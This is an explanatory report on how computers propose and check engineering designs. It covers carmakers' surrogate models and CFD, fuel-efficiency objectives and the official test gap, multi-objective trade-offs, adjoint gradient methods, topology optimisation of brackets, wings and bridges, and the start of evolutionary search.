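# Engineering design by AI: how machines search for better vehicles and other products, and how their proposals are checked

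## What it means to let a computer design

In engineering design by AI, computer programs propose and compare shapes, structures and components for a product before anyone builds it. Carmakers use these programs to lower air resistance, aircraft makers use them to make structural parts lighter, and electronics firms use them to lay out circuits. The practice is decades older than today's AI, which has made it faster and reduced the number of steps a person has to take.

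At General Motors (GM), a designer and an aerodynamicist sit at one screen and change the roofline of a digital car. In less than a minute, an AI model predicts the new shape's drag coefficient, a dimensionless measure of air resistance. GM (2026), in an April account of its design studios, reports that the team can decide on the roof in about one minute and 18 seconds. A full cycle of design and analysis used to take about two weeks. Designers released a surface and engineers simulated the airflow around it, but by the time the results came back, the designers were working on a different surface. Bryan Styles, who directs design innovation at GM, told Fast Company that the team then had to work out what the old results meant for the new shape.

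Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, works in a similar way with software from Neural Concept, a Swiss company. According to Neural Concept's *From 50 to 1,500 evaluations a day*, JLR's engineers went from about 50 design evaluations a day to about 1,500, using models trained on more than 20,000 simulations. Chris Johnston, a senior technical specialist at JLR, has said that jobs that used to take four hours now take one minute. Those jobs run 240 times faster, but the engineers complete only 30 times as many evaluations, so computing time was probably not the only bottleneck. Neural Concept's *AI-Native Aerodynamic Engineering in Practice* mentions scattered data and manual work as remaining obstacles.

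All these figures come from the carmakers or from a supplier that sells software, and they measure speed, not accuracy. Neither company treats the fast answer as final. At GM, a promising shape still goes through the full airflow simulation, perhaps a scale clay model, and then the physical wind tunnel. Styles told Fast Company that AI shortens the time between the steps of the process but doesn't change the steps. Neural Concept, which has a commercial reason to claim more, writes of its own product that "None of this replaces simulation".

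### The design loop

In the roofline case a person is still doing the designing. The model predicts, and the designer picks the next change. Once a program picks the next change as well, the whole loop can run unattended:

1. Engineers describe the design by quantities that the computer may change, called design variables. For a roof these might be its height at three points and the angle of the rear window. All the designs that the variables and their limits can describe make up the design space.
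2. A program predicts how one of those designs would perform.
3. The computer turns the prediction into a score.
4. An optimiser, the procedure that chooses which designs to try next, changes the variables.
5. The computer repeats the prediction, the scoring and the change until the score stops improving or the computing budget runs out.
6. People receive the best candidates and decide whether to build one.

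The fifth step explains why carmakers are so keen to cut the time for each evaluation from hours to minutes. Siemens, which sells engineering software, says an optimiser usually needs hundreds or thousands of evaluations. Run one after another, a thousand evaluations take five and a half months at four hours each, but only 17 hours at a minute each.

Shopping online for a suitcase illustrates the basic terms. A shopper who sorts the list by weight has set an *objective*, the number that the search should make as small or as large as possible. Ticking the box for cases that fit an airline's cabin frame adds a *constraint*, a written condition that a design must meet whatever its score. The shopper also needs the handle to stay on when the case is full, but shops have no box for that. This is an *implicit requirement*, something the product must do that appears in neither the objective nor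 the constraints. Implicit requirements are the most at risk, since the lightest case on the list may be light because its maker skimped on the handle.

Cars have the same problem in less obvious forms. Neural Concept's *From weeks to seconds* points out that a bumpier hood may protect a pedestrian's head better but worsen the airflow. An optimiser that only minimised drag would smooth such a hood flat. Engineers at a carmaker know about pedestrian safety and specify it as a requirement. Problems come from the requirements they leave out, either because they seem too obvious to mention or because nobody knows about them yet.

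The prediction in the second step can come from two kinds of program. One is a *simulator*, which predicts behaviour by solving the equations of physics approximately. Weather forecasters, for example, use a simulator that divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the equivalent for the air around a car. It takes a lot of computing. *Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026) puts one detailed evaluation of a race car at tens of thousands of core-hours, where a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. But simulation lets engineers see how a part or a whole vehicle will behave before they build it, which is why the industry has relied on it for decades (Mobility Engineering, *The Intertwining of AI and Simulation in Automotive Design*, 2026).

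A *surrogate* is a fast statistical or neural model that engineers train to imitate a simulator or a set of tests. It is usually right, but it can be wrong about a design unlike those it was trained on. GM's virtual wind tunnel is a surrogate. Scott Parrish, whose group at GM built it, says "the model is only as good as the training data." To produce that data, GM's engineers altered the shapes of a variety of vehicles and ran CFD on the results.

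A little notation makes the weak points visible. Write x for the list of design variables, f(x) for the objective and g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on for the constraints. The task is then:

minimise f(x), subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint j, with x inside its limits.

An implicit requirement is a constraint g that is missing from the list. The computer also never has the true objective f, so it minimises an estimate from a simulator or a surrogate. It likewise relies on estimates for any constraint it has to predict, such as the strength of a part.

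### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers have three words for checking a design, each with two uses, and they are often confused. One small part can help show the differences. GM redesigned a bracket for the rear hood of the Chevrolet Corvette by topology optimisation, a method for working out where in a given volume to put material. According to the Miami Herald, the new bracket is claimed to be 30% stiffer, 20% lighter and about 95% more durable than the original.

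*Verification* of a calculation means checking that the computer did it correctly. An engineer might divide the digital bracket into smaller pieces, run the analysis again and see whether the stiffness comes out the same. Verification of a product means checking the bracket against its written requirements, such as the weight limit, minimum stiffness and bolt hole positions. A correct calculation can show that the bracket isn't stiff enough, but an error in the calculation can hide that failure.

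*Validation* of a model means comparing it with reality. Someone makes the bracket, clamps it in a rig, pulls on it, and compares the measured bending with the predicted bending. The model's validated range is the set of designs and conditions for which engineers have made such comparisons. Beves, Simmonds and Dalmau Graells (2026), in *Validation Study of the Jaguar Land Rover Aerodynamic Computational Fluid Dynamics Process*, use both words in this simulation sense, and compare JLR's airflow calculations with wind-tunnel results in more than 400 test configurations. They add that this work matters more now because engineers are training AI models on simulation data and need to know how accurate those simulations were.

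Validating a product means checking whether it does what its users need. For the bracket, engineers could fit it to a car, drive the car for a winter, and see whether the hood still closes properly, whether anything rattles, and whether a mechanic can reach the bolts. Nobody will have listed some of these questions in advance, so this check has the best chance of catching an implicit requirement. Carmakers often use "validation" in this sense. GM (2026), in a June article on its virtual laboratories, describes its approach as "virtual-first" but not "virtual-only", with physical validation more targeted than before. It also says it has cut a roof-crush analysis from between 8 and 40 hours to under five minutes. The word "validated" next to a figure like that could refer to the model or to the car, so it helps to check which is meant.

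*Certification* can mean either an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets the rules or the manufacturer's own formal declaration that it does. The European Union uses the first system for cars, and the United States uses the second. The Corvette bracket is covered by the car's certification and needs none of its own. Certification does not settle the other questions, since a car can meet every rule and still have a bracket that rattles.

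### From trusses to language models

Computational tools have supported engineering design for more than 60 years, as Peckham, Raines and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Artificial Intelligence in Generative Design*. In 1960 the American engineer Lucien Schmit combined computer-based structural analysis with a numerical search for the lightest structure that would carry its loads. In early work of this kind, a person drew the arrangement of the parts and the computer adjusted their sizes, such as the thickness of the bars in a truss. Topology optimisation lets the computer choose the arrangement as well. It dates from 1988, when Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi published a method for distributing material within a volume by computer.

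In the 2010s software companies began to sell techniques that synthesise designs automatically under the name *generative design*. Cloud computing made the calculations affordable, and 3D printing made it possible to manufacture the odd, bony shapes that often resulted. Autodesk, a maker of design software, announced an alliance with GM in May 2018 to try generative design and 3D printing on future vehicles, according to Harvard's *Generative Design*. The engineer enters goals and constraints, such as the material, the manufacturing method and the budget, and the software searches for designs that meet them. Autodesk's *Driving a lighter, more efficient future of automotive part design at GM* says the software evaluates "all possible design permutations". That cannot be literally true, because ten variables with ten settings each already give ten billion designs. Every practical method samples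 the possible designs and may miss the best one.

Computers can still produce good designs. Peckham and colleagues cite three studies in which the computer's design weighed over 40%, over 50% and over 60% less than an expert's. They chose these studies to show what the technique can do, so the figures don't indicate the average result. Their review found more than 14,000 publications since 2016 on the overlap between AI and generative design, with surrogates and older search methods in use alongside newer models that output a shape directly. It listed data costs, model accuracy and interpretability as the remaining barriers. In 2025 the review still listed large language models among the field's opportunities. The newest approach of the 2020s is the language-model agent, a language model that runs design and simulation software itself in a series of steps.

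Schmit's 1960 program described a structure by numbers, analysed it, changed it and tried again. Since then, the changes have been in how much computation each prediction takes and how many steps in the loop can run without a person. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, calls the current methods "effectively the third phase in the evolution of product development for humanity", which seems too grand for changes to a loop that existed in 1960.

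### Designing the car and driving it

Anderson's remark comes from Lichtenberg (2026), *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs before building a single cell*, which also covers GM's self-driving software. That software covers more than 3 billion simulated miles a day, against about 1 million real miles a month. The customer buys it with the car, and it makes new decisions in traffic for as long as the car is on the road. An AI that helps design a roof stays in the design studio. The roof itself is an ordinary piece of metal or glass that doesn't change from day to day, and engineers can test it in a wind tunnel before anyone buys it. JLR uses both kinds of AI, with NVIDIA products supporting each. One is the platform for automated driving in JLR's new vehicles, and another displays the predictions of JLR's aerodynamic models. This report is about AI used to design products.

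GM says it simulated more than 300,000 designs for its next electric-car battery before building a single cell, using 300 million processor-hours, or about 1,000 per design. It offers this as evidence that it can halve a development process of four to five years. Chemello (2026), in *GM Fully Believes AI Will Help Make Its Cars Better And Faster*, wonders what problems the shorter process may cause the company later. Batteries with the chosen chemistry, which is rich in lithium and manganese, have a history of short life and falling voltage, but GM believes it has solved both problems. Lichtenberg expects the proof to come from a Michigan plant that will make real cells, with volume production due in 2028.

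Anyone who has to approve a computer-generated design faces two questions. The first is whether the engineers specified the right goals, so that a design with an excellent score is also one that people can use, repair and survive a crash in. The second is whether the design will perform as the computer predicts once it is built and used in real conditions.

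## Turning fuel efficiency into something a computer can minimise

"Make the car use less fuel" is a clear wish, but an optimiser needs a number to reduce. Engineers usually start from the force that resists a car moving at a steady speed on a level road:

F = ½ρ·Cd·A·v² + Crr·m·g

The first term is aerodynamic drag, where ρ is the air density, Cd the drag coefficient, A the frontal area (the area of the car's outline seen from the front) and v the speed. Because the speed is squared, doubling it quadruples the drag. The second term is rolling resistance, which comes mostly from the tyres flexing as they turn. Crr is the rolling resistance coefficient, m the car's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². This term hardly changes with speed.

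An example car has a Cd of 0.28, a frontal area of 2.2 m², a Crr of 0.009 and a mass of 1,500 kg. At 110 km/h, in air with a density of 1.2 kg/m³, the drag is about 345 newtons (N) and the rolling resistance 132 N. Cutting the drag by 10% lowers the total force by about 7%. At 50 km/h the drag is only 71 N while the rolling resistance is still 132 N, so the same 10% cut lowers the total force by about 3.5%.

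Drag depends on Cd multiplied by A, though carmakers like to quote Cd. A car with a Cd of 0.25 and a frontal area of 2.6 m² has more drag than the example car, because 0.25 × 2.6 is 0.65 and 0.28 × 2.2 is about 0.62. An optimiser that minimised Cd alone, and was free to change the car's size, could therefore pick the car with more drag.

The energy needed to move the car is the force multiplied by the distance. Driving 100 km at 110 km/h takes about 48 megajoules at the wheels, roughly the energy in a litre and a half of petrol. The car will burn about five litres, because the engine and drivetrain lose around 70% of the fuel's energy, mostly as heat. Those losses vary with how hard the engine is working, so a 7% cut in force rarely cuts fuel use by exactly 7%.

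Real driving also includes speeding up. Getting the example car to 50 km/h takes as much energy as driving 700 metres at that speed, and unless the car is a hybrid or electric, the brakes turn all of it into heat at the next red light. Auxiliary loads such as air conditioning, lights and pumps use energy by the hour, not by the kilometre, so they use more per kilometre in slow traffic. At 50 km/h, an air conditioner drawing one kilowatt uses about as much energy per kilometre as overcoming aerodynamic drag does.

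### Choosing a driving pattern

Suppose there is money for one improvement to the example car, either a smoother body with 10% less drag or a lighter one with 10% less mass.

| Improvement | Force saved at 50 km/h | Force saved at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less drag | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| 10% less mass | 6.5% | 2.8% |

The smoother car is better on the motorway and the lighter one is better in town. They break even at 68 km/h, the speed at which drag and rolling resistance are equal. Before a computer can choose between them, an engineer has to decide how much each kind of driving should count:

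f(x) = w₁·F(x, 50 km/h) + w₂·F(x, 110 km/h)

Here x is the design, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the distance that the car covers at each speed. With these numbers, the smoother body is better when more than about 22% of the distance is on motorways. Counting acceleration would raise that threshold, since a lighter car needs less energy to speed up. The same software could correctly give a taxi firm and a travelling salesman different answers for the same car, because they drive different shares of their distance on motorways.

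Regulators prescribe the driving pattern used for official fuel figures. Europe uses the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds. For most cars the sequence lasts 30 minutes, covers about 23 km and peaks at 131 km/h. The WLTP began to replace the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) in 2017. According to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024), the new test is longer and faster and accounts for optional extras, to close loopholes in the old one. Engineers can feed the same sequence of speeds into a simulation and use the fuel burned over the cycle as the objective.

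Carmakers have a financial reason to do so. A manufacturer whose new cars exceed its carbon dioxide (CO2) target pays €95 per car for each gram per kilometre of excess, according to the European Commission. The target applies to official test values, so a gram saved in the laboratory counts in full even if the car emits no less on the road.

### The gap between the test and the road

Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have carried a device that records how much fuel they use and how far they go. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a study for the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared these records with the official values for about 8 million cars. Its figures are for CO2, but they apply to fuel use too, because a litre of petrol always gives off the same amount of CO2 when it burns. The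 table shows how much real emissions exceeded the official values.

| Year of registration | Petrol | Diesel | Petrol plug-in hybrid | Diesel plug-in hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17.8% | 17.5% | 257% | 370% |
| 2022 | 18.2% | 18.5% | 318% | 427% |
| 2023 | 19.4% | 18.5% | 387% | 736% |

The petrol and diesel columns include hybrids that don't plug in. The 2023 row is the least certain, because only about 13% of that year's combustion cars are in the data. But TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, also found in data from the Netherlands that the gap for petrol and diesel cars has been rising since 2022.

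The gap between real and official fuel consumption has grown, measured from the ICCT's 2021 figure. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave a higher figure of 23.7% for petrol cars registered that year, which burned 7.9 litres per 100 km against an official 6.4. Compared with that figure, petrol cars appear to have improved, but it rests on far fewer cars than the ICCT's. This first batch of data covered only 7% of the year's cars, most of them from a handful of manufacturers, and the petrol and diesel cars were heavier than average.

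The European Environment Agency (2026) published the newest data on 3 September, adding cars registered in 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* uses these data to calculate that plug-in hybrids emitted 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the test. Conventional combustion cars emitted 169 g/km on the road, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less. T&E lobbies against plug-in hybrids, but its result continues the trend in the ICCT's table.

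Plug-in hybrids do so badly because their rating depends on a guess about their owners. This guess is the *utility factor*, U, the share of the distance that regulators expect a car to cover in the mode that draws on the battery:

rated CO2 = U × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − U) × (CO2 in engine mode)

A plug-in hybrid that emits nothing in battery mode and 150 g/km in engine mode would be rated at 30 g/km with a utility factor of 0.8, which assumes that 80% of the distance is driven on the battery. If its owner drove only 20% of the distance on the battery, the car would emit 120 g/km. The Commission concluded in its report that people charge these cars much less than the test assumes.

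Infrequent charging is only part of the explanation. The engine may still supply some power in battery mode, and Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute, found that average fuel consumption generally doesn't fall below 2.8 litres per 100 km however often owners charge. That is 64 g/km of CO2, well over twice the latest official average.

The utility factor also rises with a car's electric range, so a manufacturer can improve the rating by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not anyone plugs the car in. A stricter calculation was due in November 2026. *Émissions de CO2 : l'Europe donne un sursis jusqu'en 2030 aux hybrides rechargeables* (2026) reports that on 28 November the Commission proposed postponing it to 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. According to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*, Germany's carmakers' association welcomed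 the proposal. T&E wants the update to go ahead. The dispute is over one coefficient in the formula, and changing it affects which car rates best even if the cars stay the same.

A gap of this kind can arise without cheating. The Commission's planning for the WLTP implied a gap of about 16% for combustion cars, because a laboratory can't reproduce every headwind, hill, roof box and cold morning. The best-known case of deliberate tuning for a test is Volkswagen's software, exposed in 2015, which detected an emissions test and reduced the engine's nitrogen oxides only during the test. National authorities now have to check cars already in use for strategies that artificially improve test results.

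The average gap doesn't show how much each cause contributes, but its history gives a hint. Under the NEDC the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% in 2016, according to Díaz and colleagues. The driving cycle stayed the same, and drivers can't have changed that much in 15 years. Much of the growth probably came from carmakers getting better at the test, and some of that was legal. For example, a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves more in a test with a lot of idling than on an open road. ICCT (2024) found that the official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their real emissions fell by 5.8%. Engineers produced that result largely by hand, and an optimiser with the official cycle as its only objective could produce it faster.

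### Choosing what the computer may change

Besides defining the objective, engineers must choose x, the list of design variables. They call this choice *parametrisation*, and it determines which designs the computer can find.

The simplest method is to choose a few dimensions for the computer to vary, like the roof heights and window angle in the earlier roofline example. The search is quick and everyone involved can understand the result. But every design the computer can try is the same car with a slightly different roof. A small lip at the back of the roof might help more than any change in height, but the computer will never find it because no variable describes a lip. The limits set on each variable also exclude designs. If the rear window can tilt between 25 and 30 degrees and the best design comes out at exactly 25, a better one probably lies below 25, so it's worth asking who chose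 that limit and why.

Engineers can instead let the computer bend the whole surface, using a technique called free-form deformation. The digital car sits inside a grid of control points, like a toy car set in a block of clear rubber, and moving a point pulls the nearby surface along with it. A grid of 4 × 4 × 4 points that can each move in three directions has 192 variables, or 96 if the left and right sides of the car must match. The computer can then produce bulges and hollows that nobody defined in advance. It can't cut a hole or add a separate part such as a wing, because the technique stretches the surface without tearing it. It also can't produce details much finer than the grid spacing.

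Topology optimisation, the method behind GM's Corvette bracket, offers far more freedom. It fills a volume with small cells and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A block with 100 cells along each edge has a million variables. Holes, struts and branches can appear wherever they help, though no feature can be thinner than a cell. But engineers normally draw the block, place the bolts and choose the loads beforehand, so the computer can't move a bolt or find that the hinge would work better attached to another part of the car without a bracket.

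Each added variable gives the optimiser more to explore, and every evaluation takes time, so more variables are not always better. The choice of variables may matter more than their number. If a roofline study fixes the car's width and seating, the frontal area can barely change, so nearly all the savings have to come from the drag coefficient, Cd. A smaller car might save the most fuel, but a person would have to suggest it, because the study doesn't let the optimiser change the car's size.

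### When goals conflict

A lower roof usually reduces drag, but people have to sit under it. The table gives five possible roofs, with invented numbers.

| Roof | Drag at 110 km/h | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 320 N | 94 cm |
| B | 330 N | 97 cm |
| C | 345 N | 99 cm |
| D | 335 N | 95 cm |
| E | 340 N | 98 cm |

Roof D is easy to reject because B has less drag and more headroom. Among the remaining four, more headroom always comes with more drag. These four make up the *Pareto front* (named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto), the set of designs that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another.

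The front leaves four candidates. To get a single answer, engineers often combine the goals into a *weighted sum*:

score = drag − w × headroom

The weight w is the number of newtons of extra drag that the engineers would accept for one more centimetre of headroom, and the roof with the lowest score is chosen. A weight of 2 selects roof A, a weight of 5 selects B and a weight of 10 selects C. No weight selects E, although some buyers might like it best, because weighted sums miss designs that lie in a dent in the front. It is also easy to change the result by accident. If somebody enters the headroom in inches and leaves the weight at 5, the choice changes from B to A.

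Setting the weight to 2 is a judgement that tall passengers should stoop so that the owner can save a little fuel. Designers can set a weight without discussing that trade, but it is harder to miss when they look at the front and see that going from B to C adds 2 cm of headroom and 15 N of drag. This works well with two or three goals. With ten, almost every design beats each of the others on at least one goal, so the front rules out very few designs.

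The weight given to fuel efficiency is sometimes public. The EU charges a carmaker that exceeds its CO2 target €95 per car for each gram per kilometre over. For that carmaker, a part that cuts a car's official emissions by one gram per kilometre is worth fitting if it costs less than €95, unless customers or engineers have other reasons for or against it.

Cooling needs different treatment from headroom. A larger grille opening lets more air reach the radiator but adds drag, and once the engine has enough cooling, more brings no benefit. A weighted sum doesn't include this threshold. If the weight on cooling is low, the optimiser may close the grille until the engine overheats while towing a caravan uphill in hot weather. If the weight is high, the car carries extra drag for cooling it doesn't need. It makes more sense to write the minimum cooling as a constraint, although somebody still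 has to choose the slope, towed load and air temperature at which the car must meet it.

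## How a search works when the physics is simulated

The simplest search would try every design and keep the best. With 20 design variables and ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ designs. At four hours per simulation, the time some of JLR's jobs used to take, a million computers working in parallel would need about 46 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe. With only two values per variable, such as a high or low roof, they could finish in eight hours, but the search would skip every roof height in between.

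Practical methods use the results so far to decide which design to try next. Engineers mostly choose among gradient search, topology optimisation, evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation. The choice depends largely on how many variables the design has and how many simulations they can run.

### Following the slope downhill

Gradient search lowers a design's score the way a walker in thick fog gets down a hill, by feeling which way the ground slopes and stepping downhill. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per design variable, each giving the rate at which the score changes as that variable changes. The computer moves all the variables a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, simulates the new design and calculates the slopes again. If a step is too long and the score gets worse, the computer goes back and takes a shorter one.

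The simplest way to measure a slope is to change one variable slightly and run the simulation again. With 1,000 variables, this takes 1,001 simulations, one for the current design and one for each change. If each simulation takes four hours, choosing a single step takes 167 days of computing. A more accurate version changes each variable in both directions and takes 2,000 simulations.

The *adjoint method* finds all 1,000 slopes for about the cost of two simulations. Johnson and Edelman (2023), in *Matrix Calculus lecture notes*, derive it for a simulator that solves a set of linear equations:

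A(x)·u = b

For a bracket, u lists how far each point moves, b lists the loads, and A is a large matrix (a table of numbers) that depends on the design x. The score f depends on u. The derivation has five steps.

1. Solve A·u = b. This is the ordinary simulation, and it gives u and the score.
2. Change one variable, xₖ, slightly. The loads stay the same, so the change in A and the change in u must cancel out: (∂A/∂xₖ)·u + A·(∂u/∂xₖ) = 0. Therefore ∂u/∂xₖ = −A⁻¹·(∂A/∂xₖ)·u.
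3. Let g list how much the score changes with each entry of u. The slope is then ∂f/∂xₖ = −gᵀ·A⁻¹·(∂A/∂xₖ)·u, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.
4. Worked out from right to left, this formula needs a new set of equations solved for every variable. But gᵀ·A⁻¹ is the same for all of them, so the computer can find it once by solving Aᵀ·v = g. This is the adjoint equation, and it costs about as much as the first simulation.
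5. For every variable, calculate ∂f/∂xₖ = −vᵀ·(∂A/∂xₖ)·u. This takes only multiplication and addition, which are cheap.

If the score also depends directly on the design, as weight does, the slope has one more term, which is easy to calculate.

For example, a spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre (N/mm) stretches by 10 mm under a load of 100 N. If the score is the stretch, then g is 1 and v is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. The slope is −0.1 × 1 × 10 = −1, so one extra N/mm of stiffness should shorten the stretch by about 1 mm. A spring of 11 N/mm stretches by 9.1 mm under the same load, which is 0.9 mm less.

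The entries of v also measure how strongly a disturbance at each place would affect the score (Giles, 1998, *The Adjoint Approach to Design, Data Assimilation and Error Analysis*). For a car, v has values throughout the surrounding air, and engineers can use them to colour a map of the body that shows where pushing the surface in or out would lower the drag. Designers can use this map to change the shape themselves, without an optimiser.

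The airflow equations are not linear, so the first simulation has to approach its answer in rounds, but the adjoint equation is still linear. Programs don't always reach the ideal of about two simulations' worth of time. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) measured one adjoint program that took as long as four simulations, which is still far less than 1,001.

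Olivier Pironneau introduced the basic methods for shaping objects in a flow in 1974, and Antony Jameson developed adjoint methods for aircraft in 1988, according to the review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024). Researchers use the same mathematics, under the name backpropagation, to train neural networks.

The method saves computation only when there are many variables and few quantities to predict. Giles points out that each strict constraint needs a separate adjoint calculation. Thirty stress limits on a bracket would add thirty calculations to every step. Engineers can instead add a penalty to the score for breaking a limit, but then they have to choose the penalty's weight, which is difficult.

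Two aerodynamic examples show how many steps a search can take. *An Implicit Discrete Adjoint Gas-Kinetic Scheme for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (2026) started from a standard wing section at one and a half times the speed of sound and cut its drag by more than 50% in 20 design cycles by making it more slender. A real wing also has to hold fuel and a supporting structure, so its designers would need to limit how thin it could become. *Eilmer* (2022), which describes a program for simulating very fast flows, tested its adjoint method on a slender body whose best shape is known to be curved. The search introduced a slight curve and cut the drag from shock waves by about 7% in 66 iterations.

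Every step of the search needs a new simulation, which is still a problem for whole cars. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) calls the adjoint approach "extremely expensive" for car drag and instead uses a surrogate model trained on simulations of 836 cars.

Gradient search finds a *local optimum*, a design that no small change can improve. The walker in the fog stops at the bottom of the first valley, even if a deeper one lies over the next ridge. Christianson and Gramacy (2023), in *Robust expected improvement for Bayesian optimization*, use a test curve with one variable, from 0 to 1, and three valleys, near 0.15, 0.55 and 0.9. The valley near 0.9 is the shallowest, but a gradient search that starts at 1 will stop there. Starting from several places improves the odds of finding the deepest valley, but can't rule out a deeper one elsewhere.

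### Deciding where the material goes

Topology optimisation uses gradient search on a very large number of variables. In its most common form, the *density method*, these are the cell densities ρ, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid. Engineers usually ask for the stiffest part that a fixed amount of material can make:

minimise C = Fᵀ·u

subject to K(ρ)·u = F, total volume ≤ V*, and 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1 in every cell.

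C is the *compliance*, the work that the loads do in bending the part, so a low compliance means a stiff part. F lists the loads, and u lists the resulting movements. The part bends until its internal forces balance the loads, and the equation K(ρ)·u = F expresses this equilibrium. V* is the limit on material.

A density of 0.5 is useful to the optimiser, because it allows gradual changes, but useless to a workshop that has to make the part from solid aluminium. The method therefore makes intermediate densities a bad bargain by setting the stiffness of a cell to

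E(ρ) = ρ³·E₀

where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material. A half-dense cell uses half the material and has 0.5³, or one eighth, of the stiffness. Suppose two cells side by side share a load and there is enough material to fill one of them. Filling one and emptying the other gives a stiffness of 1 × E₀. Spreading the material evenly gives two eighths, or 0.25 × E₀. The optimiser therefore tends to move material until nearly every cell is full or empty. This rule is known as SIMP, for solid isotropic material with penalisation.

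The search usually begins with the same grey density in every cell. The computer calculates how the block bends and then, for each cell, how much stiffness a little more material would add. It moves material from cells where it adds little stiffness to cells where it adds more, then calculates the bending again. Adding material to a cell never makes the part less stiff, so without the volume limit the answer would be a solid block. When the score is the compliance of the whole part, the adjoint solution v equals u, so the computer doesn't need to calculate v separately.

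Unfortunately, the cube creates many local optima. Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, dealt with this by starting with an exponent of 1, at which half the material gives half the stiffness, and increasing it to 3 in steps of 0.25 over 400 design cycles. The rough layout can then form before the penalty forces each cell to be either solid or empty. The result is still a local optimum, but usually a good one.

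Without further measures, the output may contain patches of alternating full and empty cells, like a chessboard. The full cells touch each other only at their corners, and a simple simulator overestimates how stiff this pattern is. The design also changes whenever someone refines the grid, because smaller cells lead to more and thinner struts.

A *filter* helps with both problems. It replaces each density with a weighted average of the densities nearby, as blurring a photograph removes fine detail. A chessboard pattern becomes grey, and the cubic rule makes grey a poor use of material. A strut much thinner than the filter's radius also turns grey, so the radius sets an approximate minimum thickness. If a foundry can't cast walls thinner than 4 mm, engineers can choose the radius to match, and add further rules to enforce the limit more strictly.

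The edges are still slightly grey at the end. Engineers pick a density above which a cell counts as solid, draw a smooth surface around the solid cells and analyse the part again, because rounding the densities changes its stiffness. A minimum thickness also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make the part, since a design with a sealed hollow can meet the limit and still be impossible to machine.

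### A wing with a billion cells

Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark applied the density method to the inside of a full-size airliner wing, like that of a Boeing 777, in *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (*Nature*, 2017). They divided the wing into about 1.1 billion cells, none longer than 0.8 cm on a side. This was more than a hundred times the resolution of previous work.

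Conventional wings contain spars, which run along the wing, and ribs, which run across it. An earlier study by other researchers used 150,000 cells, the largest about 10 cm long, and its optimised wing had nothing resembling either. Those researchers could not tell whether they had left out some important physics or found a promising new structure. *TopWing*, a set of slides about the wing project by Aage, Sigmund and colleagues (2016), compares such coarse cells to Duplo, the large toy bricks for small children. With the wing project's finer cells, ribs and spars did appear, along with curved and diagonal members that conventional wings don't have, so the coarse cells were probably at least part of the reason the earlier wing had no ribs.

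The 2017 study estimates a wing mass 2–5% lower than in current designs, which would save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane each year. The weight reduction is modest compared with the 40% and more that Peckham and colleagues cite for other structures, but engineers have already been making airliner wings lighter for decades.

The estimate was also made without several checks that a real wing would have to pass. The 2016 slides list buckling, vibration and the interaction between the air and the bending wing among the effects left out. Buckling is the sudden folding of a thin panel under compression, and lift compresses the upper skin of a wing in flight. Adding material to prevent buckling could reduce the saving. The calculation used three load cases, two at cruise speed and one for the engine. The slides propose checking the result against more than 100 load situations and repeating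 the search with any that it fails. They also predict industrial use "in a few decades". Aage told the magazine Cosmos that the wing would be very hard to build with the technology of the time.

Baandrup and colleagues optimised the deck structure of a suspension bridge, based on the Osman Gazi Bridge in Turkey, with 2.1 billion design variables. The resulting design was too complicated to build, but they found a practical use for it. The calculation took 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores. Changing the variables one at a time would have taken the same machine more than 11,000 years for a single step of the optimisation.

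The engineers then copied the main features of the intricate shape in ordinary steel plates. They used six internal cross-walls per section instead of five, curved four of them towards the cables, and added panels where the cables attach. This simplified version was stiff enough to allow a weight saving of 12.7%. Optimising the plate thicknesses raised the saving to 28.4%. An earlier study had reached only 13.8% by adjusting thicknesses in the conventional layout, a method that could not curve a wall or add a sixth. The optimisation did not include fatigue or buckling. The team argues that fatigue should be no worse, since the stresses barely changed, but says a full design would have to check both.

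### Breeding designs

A wheel designer may have to choose between aluminium and magnesium, or between five spokes and six. Gradients can't guide these choices, because there are no designs between the options: a wheel can't have 5.3 spokes. Gradients may also be unavailable because the simulation software doesn't calculate them, or unhelpful because the result jumps when one part touches another in a crash. *Evolutionary search* can still work in these cases, because it needs only a score for each design.

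The computer might begin with 50 random wheels and simulate them all. It keeps the better ones as parents (*selection*). It makes new wheels by mixing features from two parents, such as the rim of one and the spokes of the other (*recombination*). It also makes random changes, such as adding a spoke or thickening the rim (*variation*). It then simulates the new wheels and repeats the process, usually carrying over the best wheel found so far so it isn't lost.

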